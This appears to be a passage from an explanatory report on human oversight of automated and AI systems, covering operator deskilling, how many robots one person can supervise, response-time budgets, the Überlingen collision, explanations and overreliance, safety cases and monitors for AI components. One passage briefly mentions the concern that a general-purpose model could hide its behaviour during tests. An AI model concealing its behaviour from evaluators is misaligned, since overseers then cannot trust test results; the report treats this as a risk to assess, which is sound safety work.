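The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.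 The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, the rate on days without AI was 22.4%. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Several differences between the two studies may explain why their results differ.

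| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI, before and after | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Timing of the later colonoscopies | On days without AI, while the centre still used it on other days | After the clinic had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
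| Success rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% experienced, 31.9% inexperienced |
| Success rate later, without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% experienced, 36.3% inexperienced |

Neither change in the Norwegian trial was statistically significant after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less thoroughly while they regularly use AI and recover once it is removed. That seems plausible, but the two results may also differ less than they appear to, because the Norwegian data on experienced doctors can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. These doctors also may not have relied on AI enough to change their habits, since it didn't improve their detection rate while they were using it.

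The Polish result has other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and thinks a change of habit is more likely. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy didn't change.

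The Polish situation is the relevant one for a remote operator, because the automation is normally on and the operator occasionally has to manage without it. The operator misses the fault whether they have lost a skill or only a habit, but the remedy is very different. A short reminder or a few unaided runs might restore a habit, while a lost skill would need retraining.

The Norwegian trial also tested whether people learn from working with AI. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while AI marked them (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but when the AI was taken away they were not significantly better than before. So a company can't assume that operators will learn a good system's skills by working alongside it.

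### How many machines can one person supervise?

Employers save money when one person supervises several machines. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out, a measure of how many machines one person can supervise. It is calculated from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with it.

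number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one operator can supervise 8/2 + 1 = 5 robots. The added 1 is the robot the operator is attending to while the other four work alone. The operator attends to robot A from minute 0 to 2, robot B from 2 to 4, and so on up to robot E from 8 to 10. At minute 10, robot A has worked alone for 8 minutes and needs attention again.

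This operator's schedule has no gaps, so if robot C has an unplanned problem that takes two minutes to fix, every later robot waits two minutes longer than it should and the operator can't catch up. Fan-out is therefore a poor choice for a safety limit, because it is the largest number of machines that one person can keep working when nothing goes wrong.

We can find a safer number by asking how quickly the operator would respond to an alarm that sounds at a random moment. Suppose harm occurs 30 seconds after the alarm, and the operator always finishes the current intervention before responding.

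| Robots per operator | Share of time occupied | Alarms that get attention within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 85% |

With four robots, for example, the operator is free for 20% of alarms. A quarter of the remaining alarms, or another 20% of the total, come in the last 30 seconds of a two-minute intervention, so the operator can still respond within 30 seconds. The other 60% get attention too late. Even with one robot, 15% of alarms do. If harm follows within 30 seconds, the robot needs an automatic response, however few robots each person supervises. If the operator has ten minutes to respond, four robots may be fine.

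In practice, fan-out varies a great deal with the task and the machine. In a remote search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014), it was 1.66 with robots that couldn't plan their own actions and 2.30 with robots that could, which effectively means one robot per person versus two. Timing data from pilot studies in *FleetScape* (2026) imply roughly 9 to 12 inspection drones per pilot, given that each drone requires interaction about every 263 seconds. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which an operator commanded 8 to 12 robots, and adds that the number rises if one command can direct several robots at once.

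*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on an operator who helps ten robots as they learn to handle objects. In tests of the most demanding task, a single robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten would occupy the operator for an estimated 31% of the time. That average doesn't show how many robots may need help at once. Ten trucks that lose the same communications link, as in the mine incidents described earlier, would all stop together.

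It is easy to leave out of a fan-out estimate the time an operator needs to understand a situation. In their slides *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) distinguish three reasons why a drone waits: the operator is solving its problem, is busy with another drone, or hasn't yet understood the new situation. If the operator in the example above needs an extra minute to work out what each robot is doing, interaction time rises from two minutes to three and fan-out falls from 5 to 3.7, so the operator can handle only three robots.

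Fan-out can also underestimate how many robots one operator can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest manageable team is never smaller than fan-out and is sometimes larger, depending on how much the times vary and the order in which the operator serves the robots. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, a better order than first come, first served considerably increased the rate of coverage. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) offer a model that they say is more accurate than those based on neglect time. These improvements matter for productivity, but safety depends mainly on what happens to a robot while it waits, and a survey robot can sit idle for five minutes without harming anyone.

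### Practice and simulators

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for fading skill is to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. A tank crawler's operator can easily do this by steering it across one section of floor without the software. A nuclear site may not want anyone to practise on its real ventilation system, so its operators would need a simulator. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions.

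No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Lisanne Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems as well as fixed responses. She also thinks that the most successful systems may need the most training, because people so rarely get a chance to intervene. That training could reduce the savings on labour for which a company bought the system.

Training has had mixed results in helping people catch a system's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training were better at detecting such errors later. But they also report that the benefits of training, and of showing users how confident a system is, have been inconsistent across studies. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from an AI model. Their training may have helped somewhat, but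 knowing that AI makes mistakes in general was not enough for them to catch specific ones. Practice with the errors that their particular system makes seems likely to help more.

### Changing what reaches the operator

Since people are bad at watching for rare events, Bainbridge would give that job to an alarm. She warns, however, that too many flashing lights confuse people, and that somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails, which may call for "alarms on alarms". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a pump controller keeps raising its output to hold the flow steady, the operator sees a normal flow while the pump wears out. An alarm on the controller's output would reveal the problem earlier than an alarm on the flow.

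Some attempts to keep people attentive don't work well. Plants have made operators write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Simulating failures of the automatic system would give operators more to do, but she expects that they would stop trusting the system. A mine could avoid some of this problem by telling its controllers that it runs test alarms. It could then trigger one on a quiet night shift and record how long they take to find the right truck. The number of trucks per controller should depend on that response time.

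One tested way to reduce overreliance is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly counters the influence of the system's suggestion, although people like such systems less. An engineer checking a tank floor could mark the suspicious plates from the raw readings before opening the software's assessment. This takes time, so it suits inspection reports much better than collision warnings.

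Another approach is to send people only the doubtful cases. In the research that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, restricting people to this set made the joint decisions more accurate. The method also reduces boredom, since every case that reaches the person needs a decision. But nobody reviews the cases in which the system acts on a single wrong answer, so an owner would still want to check a random sample of the cases it handles alone.

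### Oversight as a job worth doing

Supervising a machine is often unpleasant work. Bainbridge says one of the worst types of job is one that is very boring but very responsible, with no chance to gain or keep the skills it requires. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control. The operators may have wanted something to do, or to be sure they could still run the process by hand.

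Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what would make such work better. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers. Many began checking every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistakes the system tends to make. The main things they said they needed were a clear role, insight into how the AI decides, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers.

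Faas and colleagues used these wishes and research on job satisfaction to write twelve recommendations for designing oversight displays. They haven't yet shown that people who use such displays catch more errors. Grading exams is also far less urgent than supervising trucks, and a controller who only looks at interesting cases could miss a deadly one that looks dull. Contact with colleagues is probably the easiest wish to meet in a control room, since two people can take turns watching and each can notice when the other has stopped paying attention.

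A good job also includes spare time. In simulations, operator teams with spare capacity did better than teams working at or near their limit. This spare time reduces the saving from remote supervision, because the company pays people who may at times have nothing urgent to do. A mine could give them useful work that they can drop at once, such as reviewing yesterday's near misses, or assign one controller no scheduled trucks, leaving that person free to answer unplanned alarms. An alarm would then wait only if that controller was already handling another.

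## What can transparency achieve when a system decides faster than a person can?

A controller with no other duties can answer an alarm within seconds, but some machines have finished acting by then. Whether a person can step in depends on a comparison:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when intervention would still work. The time to act includes the machine's own response, such as braking. A good display helps a person notice and understand the problem faster, but it can't make up for a fault that develops faster than human reflexes.

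### Three time budgets

In a power grid, a protection relay detects a short circuit and triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the faulty equipment. Britain's Grid Code requires power stations on the 400,000-volt network to clear such faults within 80 milliseconds. People need about 250 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody can supervise a relay while it works.

An airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, leaves more time. It tracks radio signals from nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if it predicts a conflict. Above 20,000 feet, it does this 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to the US aviation regulator's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The designers assumed that pilots would reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, within five seconds. Pilots who do so can move about 750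 feet up or down before the other aircraft arrives. If they discuss the instruction for 20 seconds before responding, they can move only about 250 feet. The 35 seconds are enough because TCAS has already detected the conflict and chosen the maneuver, so the pilots only have to notice the instruction and follow it.

The third case is a robot's emergency stop. Suppose someone walks towards a moving robot arm from one metre away while a colleague stands at the stop button. ISO 13855, an international standard for positioning safety sensors, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the person reaches the arm in about 0.6 seconds. If the colleague takes one second to press the button and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop (both invented figures), the arm stops too late. A light curtain, which stops the machine when someone breaks its beam, might respond in 0.03 seconds, so the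 arm would stop in time. The button is still useful when a problem develops slowly, for example when an arm keeps pushing against a pipe.

### What people can know before, during and after

When the budget is too short, people have to exercise their control in advance, by deciding what the machine may do and where. For this they need to know its limits, preferably as numbers. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. Its safety requirements include:

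- locating a fire to within 200 metres
- alerting the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start
- recognising 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area
- raising no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month

A fire chief can plan around these numbers without knowing how the network recognises smoke. For instance, the chief can see that the service still needs another way to find the 5% of fires the network misses.

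Test results are weaker support for such limits in AI than in ordinary software. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives several reasons. A small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, so a system may pass two similar tests and fail on a case between them. It usually performs best in the situations most common in its training data. After retraining, it may make new errors with no apparent connection to what the developers changed, which means that much of the old test evidence no longer applies.

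While the machine runs, a simple status display can tell people whether it is inside its operating envelope and whether it could start moving again by itself. The fast work of checking has to go to automatic monitors. Adelard distinguishes three types:

- An environment monitor checks that conditions and inputs are within the approved range, such as enough light for a robot's cameras.
- A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI component, such as low confidence in its own output.
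- A behaviour monitor checks or limits what the component does, for example by keeping a vehicle inside a fixed area or a valve within set positions.

Health monitors are the weakest because the confidence value usually comes from the component that may be wrong. Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or using it to calculate reliability. Environment monitors work less well with complex inputs, because checking whether a camera image resembles the training images is much harder than checking whether a temperature is below 60 degrees. Behaviour monitors look like the best choice wherever engineers can state the limit simply. Habli and colleagues describe one that prevents a drone's AI component from sending sudden, large changes to the propellers. However, tight limits prevent the machine from doing some useful things, and nobody can write a simple limit for judging whether a steel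 plate is sound.

A monitor also needs a way to respond when it finds a problem. Adelard expects that it will usually hand over to a person, because if a conventional system could do the AI's job, the owner would have installed that instead. But if a person can't take over in the time available, the monitor has to put the machine into a safe state before calling for help.

Investigators can use recorded data to prevent future accidents, though not the one that was recorded. After two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002, investigators used the flight recorders, the radio recordings and a salvaged memory module from a collision avoidance system (TCAS) to reconstruct events to the second.

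### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near the town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations about three metres apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone line, and an unexpected arrival at a nearby airport kept drawing him to the other screen. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

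| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews about nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, while the controller is busy with the other aircraft. |
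| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot says again that TCAS says "climb". |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction at once. When the copilot objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb, the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and began to descend about two seconds after its instruction, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation. So both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet.

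TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, which works only if both comply. It can reverse an instruction that isn't working, but here it issued stronger versions of its original instructions. The controller didn't know that the Boeing's crew had been instructed to descend. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was approaching from the left.

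The commander's choice was consistent with his training, so blaming him alone would be unfair. According to the FAA's account, the Tupolev's operations manual put the controller's instructions first, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing operator's manual clearly told crews to follow TCAS, and its crew did so. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes, along with the practice of leaving one controller on duty while the other rested.

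In October 2002, before publishing its final report, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, give TCAS instructions priority over those of controllers. Eleven days after the accident, Japanese investigators had asked for the same change in their report on a 2001 near-collision, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a commercial aviation site. The article dates ICAO's rule change to November 2003. According to FlightGlobal's summary of the wording BFU wanted, pilots should follow a TCAS instruction whatever the controller says and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

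A better explanation from TCAS would probably not have saved these aircraft, because the crew had no time to study one. The commander needed to know before take-off which instruction to obey. The controller needed to see the instructions TCAS had given the pilots, so BFU recommended sending them to controllers' screens automatically.

The rule makes sense for TCAS because the system coordinates both aircraft and has more up-to-date information than a busy controller. Generalising it to every fast machine would be a mistake. A mine with automatic brakes on its trucks should decide in advance whether a controller may override them, based on how often the brakes are wrong and what happens when they are.

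### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

When there is more time, a system can show reasons along with its answer, in the hope that people will notice bad reasons and reject the wrong answers. In experiments, this has worked less often than one might expect.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result. The average covers many kinds of tasks and explanations, so some explanations may still help.

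*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians when an AI's advice is systematically wrong. The study gave 457 American hospital clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. When clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Others also saw an image explanation highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. Those parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which was evidence of the model's error, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

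Explanations can increase overreliance on AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, possibly because an explanation makes any answer look better supported.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with help from an AI. In hard mazes, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when its explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. The explanation made no such difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer without help.

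This suggests judging an explanation in a tank inspection by whether the engineer can use it to check the verdict. A heat map of the areas that influenced the software's verdict gives the engineer little to check. If the raw thickness readings appear next to the verdict, the engineer can see within a minute that a plate marked sound is only half as thick as its neighbours. Adelard is sceptical of current explanation methods because it thinks an explanation helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current methods don't achieve this. Raw readings avoid part of this problem because they don't describe the software's reasoning.

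### Is a proven opaque system better than a weaker one that people can understand?

If explanations so often fail, an owner might buy the system with the fewest errors. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London argues that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could harm patients' health.

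Suppose, to use invented figures, that an opaque inspection system misses 1 in 100 serious defects and an explainable one misses 3 in 100. The explainable system would do as well only if its explanations helped engineers catch two of every three defects it missed. Given the experiments above, an owner shouldn't expect explanations to help that much.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that models people can understand often perform as well as opaque ones, at least on well-structured data with meaningful variables. Pump pressures and thickness readings fit this description quite well, but camera images of a cluttered nuclear cell fit it much less well. A robot that has to navigate such a cell will probably need an opaque model.

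The word "proven" poses a more serious difficulty. If a system gets through 300 independent trials without a failure, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the machine will work, and a one-off job such as dismantling a nuclear building offers few chances to run trials like that. If the developers retrain the model halfway through the job, they can't simply add the earlier trials to the later ones.

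The relay and TCAS also support London's side less than they seem to. Both act too fast for people to follow at the time, but engineers wrote their rules, which other engineers can inspect. A neural network may have no comparable rules, so its owner depends far more on testing.

London's argument seems right about operators, who can work safely with a system they can't explain if its limits are well established. But it doesn't justify a supplier keeping those limits, the test conditions and the failure records secret, because without them nobody can know whether the system is reliable in this particular tank.

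### Safety cases

An owner who wants to rely on such a system needs to present the evidence in a form that others can challenge. Many British industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The regulator sets the goal, and the developer or operator has to show how the system meets it.

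Habli and colleagues at the University of York call their version for AI the BIG argument, for balanced, integrated and grounded. It has several layers, and each claim in a lower layer supports one above it.

| Layer | What the developer or owner has to show | Illustration for a robot in a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed | Recovery crews don't bear all the remaining danger while others get the benefit |
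| Whole system | The robot, its monitors and its staff keep the hazards under control, inside and outside the intended conditions | It stops and can't restart when someone approaches |
| AI model | The model meets the safety requirements that the system gives it | It detects a person in dust and poor light |

In this structure, transparency requires developers to disclose how they built the model, including why they chose the training data. It also requires any explanation of the model's outputs to suit the person who receives it.

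In May 2026, two of the York researchers applied the approach to factories. In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins and McDermid (2026) propose a single safety case that covers ethics, system engineering and the AI itself. Their examples include autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots. Without a single case, a robot maker, a software supplier and a factory owner might each assume that one of the others has dealt with a hazard.

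Habli and colleagues describe how tracing a hazard through the layers helped improve an AI system that learned to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians knew that suddenly changing the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can cause serious harm. The developers compared the system's recommendations with what doctors had done in the same 2,160 dosing decisions. The system recommended large changes in 35% of them, whereas the doctors had made such changes in 3%. The developers then changed the training to penalise large changes, which reduced the system's figure to 8%. They needed to know what to look for, but could find the problem without an explanation of any single recommendation.

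York researchers also tried the method on a robot arm for nuclear decommissioning. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes how the arm learns to sort objects inside a contaminated glovebox, a sealed box in which workers normally handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The team analysed how each function could fail and derived requirements, such as placing objects correctly and not damaging the box. They trained the arm in a simulator and built a physical test rig with 3D-printed mock fuel pellets and a makeshift glass wall that can confuse the cameras. Because they trained the arm in a simulator, they also have to show that the simulator's physics is accurate enough and that the simulated box resembles the real one.

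The analysis doesn't rely on anyone correcting the arm by hand, which is sensible if the arm can break something faster than an operator can respond. But it assumes that the objects are already disentangled. At a real site, a person or another machine would have to disentangle them first, and a complete safety case would have to include the danger to anyone doing that work.

There is little solid evidence that safety cases make industries safer. Habli and colleagues, who promote the method, acknowledge this and say that organisations adopt it mostly because it seems sensible. A safety case can also turn into paperwork, a risk identified in a review after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. A regulator who receives a thick document should therefore ask how its writers tried to prove themselves wrong. Imrie told an audience from the nuclear industry that deliberately testing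 a system until it fails provides invaluable data, and the records of such tests are probably the most useful part of the document.

### When robots run on general-purpose models

Most of this reasoning assumes a model built for one job. Some developers now give robots and vehicles large general-purpose models, trained on text and images, which can follow spoken instructions and plan tasks that nobody programmed. Hospitals, factories and homes might all use the same model. This conflicts with the idea of a safety case, which covers a specific use in a specific environment.

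Habli and colleagues describe how developers of these models have moved from asking whether a model is safe in a particular setting, such as this glovebox, to asking whether it could do something dangerous anywhere, such as helping someone to build a weapon or hiding its behaviour during tests. Developers then argue that the model lacks the capability, that outside controls contain it, or that the model can be trusted not to misuse it. Habli and colleagues noted in 2025 that this kind of argument was at an early stage and had not yet been independently scrutinised. They want developers to test for such capabilities in general, and then to make a separate case for each use. A robot needs both, because a model that would never help to build a weapon can still mistake a pressurised pipe for scrap.

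A robot that plans its own work is harder to test than a model that labels steel plates. The model has two possible answers, while the robot can combine its actions in a practically unlimited number of ways. Adelard considers it unlikely that anyone could identify all the possible sequences, let alone determine which are safe. Instructions in ordinary language add another problem. A person told to clear the floor would know not to throw away the dosimeters, but nothing in the instruction rules that out for a robot.

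These models can also produce fluent accounts of their reasoning, which may look like the transparency that earlier systems lacked. Operators should be careful with them. Adelard doubts that AI models will be able to explain their own behaviour meaningfully, because the behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than an understanding of the plant. A convincing account could also lead to the overreliance that Bansal and colleagues observed with simpler explanations.

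Updates may also come from outside. If the robot's owner rents the model from a software company, that company may replace it with a version that scores better in general but worse in this building. The owner would need a contract that prevents the company from changing the version, or enough time and money to repeat the tests.

These models may still be usable within the time budget, because planning can be slow even when movement is fast. A general-purpose model could propose the order in which to cut a set of pipes, and engineers could spend an afternoon checking the plan in a simulation of the room. A simpler controller would then carry out the approved steps, with fixed limits on speed, force and reach that don't depend on the model. Gaube and colleagues include a similar possibility in their account of oversight, in which technology helps people with monitoring. This arrangement loses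 some of the flexibility the owner wanted from the model, since the robot has to stop until it gets a new plan when it finds a pipe that isn't in the simulation.

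## Where do the aims conflict, and how can a conflict be settled?

A robot that stops for a new plan whenever it meets an unexpected pipe works more slowly, but its engineers stay in control and nobody gets hurt. Most owners can accept the slower work. The serious conflicts arise when keeping control, or insisting on an explanation, leads to deaths. Engineers can avoid some of these conflicts through design. Others remain because the person the machine would replace was protecting somebody else.

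### Removal from danger against human control

An operator who has left the hazardous area depends on a signal to control the machine. If the signal fails, the machine has to stop or continue alone, and either choice has a drawback. At the Western Australian mine described earlier, two driverless trucks stopped during a communications failure, and the mine sent two operators on foot to board them. Stopping kept the trucks from driving unsupervised, but it brought people back into the danger from which automation had removed them.

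A machine that can finish or break off its task alone needs fewer rescues. In one case study, Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a drone that patrols an area, finds fires with a thermal camera and sprays them without human intervention. A ground station can start, stop and override it. When its battery runs low, it returns to its starting point or lands immediately. Either response would also suit a lost signal. Returning is usually better, because a drone that lands immediately may come down in the fire or on somebody. But without a signal nobody can correct its course on the way back, so people can control the return flight only by choosing the route beforehand.

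Better design removes much of this conflict. A second radio link makes losing the signal less likely. If a tank crawler's cable is strong enough to drag it back to the hatch, nobody has to climb in after it. In the workshop's nuclear case, the inspection robot's charging station is outside the room that holds the radioactive material, so people can reach it.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the safeguard is a person on board. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was exposed to the same traffic as any other driver. A mine that puts a safety driver in the cab of a new automated truck keeps that person in danger throughout the trial. The mine can shorten this period by running the early tests with an empty cab on a closed road, where a truck that leaves its route hits a bank of earth rather than a person.

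### Human control against speed

Waiting for a person to act can cause the accident that the person is there to prevent. Avery, in the Arizona State Law Journal, describes the Tempe crash as a handoff in which the car's AI passed control to the safety driver at the last second. The software recognised the collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for such a handoff to achieve much.

Uber had delayed the car's emergency braking because of false alarms, which are the main argument against letting a machine act at once. Suppose a haul truck's sensors trigger 1,000 braking alarms a year, of which only 10 are real (all the figures here are invented). If the truck always brakes immediately, it makes 990 unnecessary stops and, at two minutes each, loses 33 hours of driving. If a controller has to approve each stop, the mine saves most of that time. But if four of the ten real hazards leave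 less time than the controller needs, the mine has four collisions a year.

For the mine, 33 hours is a small loss. On a motorway, an unnecessary emergency stop can itself cause a collision, so the conflict might be settled differently there. The conflict between control and speed is therefore severe only when the protective action can cause harm.

Where stopping is harmless, most of the conflict can be settled by a rule that lets the machine stop on its own but restart only after a person approves. The person can take time to decide because the machine is already stopped. If the two Western Australian trucks had followed this rule, they wouldn't have driven off while the operators were boarding them.

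People can also defeat an automatic protection when they have plenty of time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. The reactor shut itself down after a fault, and backup pumps started within seconds. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought too much water was flowing and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the core melted. A local journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened.

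This accident is a weaker case against human override than it seems, because the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, and were misled when that tank stayed full. A rule against switching off the pumps would have prevented this accident, but might cause a different one when the automatic system is wrong. A water gauge would help in both cases. Some apparent conflicts between control and safety are really failures of transparency, and fixing the display has fewer drawbacks than choosing between the person and the machine.

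### Transparency against performance

In the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, doctors with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than doctors without it. If, for the sake of transparency, a screening programme refused to use any software whose reasoning its doctors couldn't follow, it would find up to 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women, unless an understandable system did equally well.

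Engineers can reduce this drawback by dividing the machine into parts. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection robot discussed at a workshop. It has an ordinary control system for tasks such as navigation and mapping, and a separate safety system that monitors whether the robot is keeping to its safety rules and corrects it if not. Engineers use formal methods to prove mathematically that the monitoring part behaves as specified. The owner can then use a complicated system for the difficult work and a simple one to limit the damage. The regulators and assurance bodies at the workshop wanted tests to demonstrate that the two systems are independent, since a fault that disabled both would make the safety system useless.

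Like the behaviour monitors described earlier, this works only for rules that engineers can write down. For detection tasks such as finding corrosion, the owner still has to choose between a system that is easier to understand and one that misses fewer defects.

### The tank calculation with the neighbours included

In the tank example, the robot prevented 0.0038 expected crew deaths a year, but that calculation left out everyone outside the tank. Suppose that a large release of the tank's contents would kill ten people, and that the robot misses some defects that an inspector would have found. If these misses raise the yearly chance of a release by 0.00038, or about one extra release every 2,600 years, they add 10 × 0.00038 = 0.0038 expected deaths a year, which cancels the reduction in crew deaths.

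No owner will ever notice such a change at one site. The owner can, however, break it down into quantities that are easier to estimate:

extra chance of a release = serious defects per year × extra share missed × chance that a missed defect leads to a release

Suppose one in 50 missed defects leads to a deadly release. The table shows how much worse the robot can be than the inspector at finding defects before it causes more deaths than it prevents.

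| Serious defects per year at the site | Extra share of defects the robot can miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (one every ten years) | 19 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 3.8 percentage points |
| 1 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.95 percentage points |

Even a mediocre robot saves lives overall at a new site with little corrosion, but at an old site with two serious defects a year, it has to be almost as good as the inspector to do so. Whether a supplier can truthfully call its robot "safer than manual inspection" therefore depends on the site.

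The table's figures can also be used to estimate how transparency affects safety. In the previous section's example, the explainable system missed two more serious defects in every 100 than the opaque one. At a site with one serious defect a year, the extra misses would add 1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.004 expected deaths a year. This would cancel the robot's entire benefit to the crew, unless the explanations helped engineers catch most of the extra misses.

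The robot does have the advantage of inspecting more often, because the owner doesn't have to empty the tank first. If it misses 10% of defects on each visit, it would miss only 1% after two visits, provided the misses are independent. Often they won't be. For example, a robot that can't reach the plates around a support column will miss the defects there however many times it inspects.

Worker safety and public safety can conflict because the inspector goes into the tank to protect the neighbours from a leak. Suppose replacing the inspector with a robot raises the chance of a release by only 0.0002 a year. This adds 0.002 expected deaths a year among the neighbours but still saves 0.0018 overall. The neighbours are worse off, though, and nobody consulted them. Unlike the inspector, they aren't paid for the risk.

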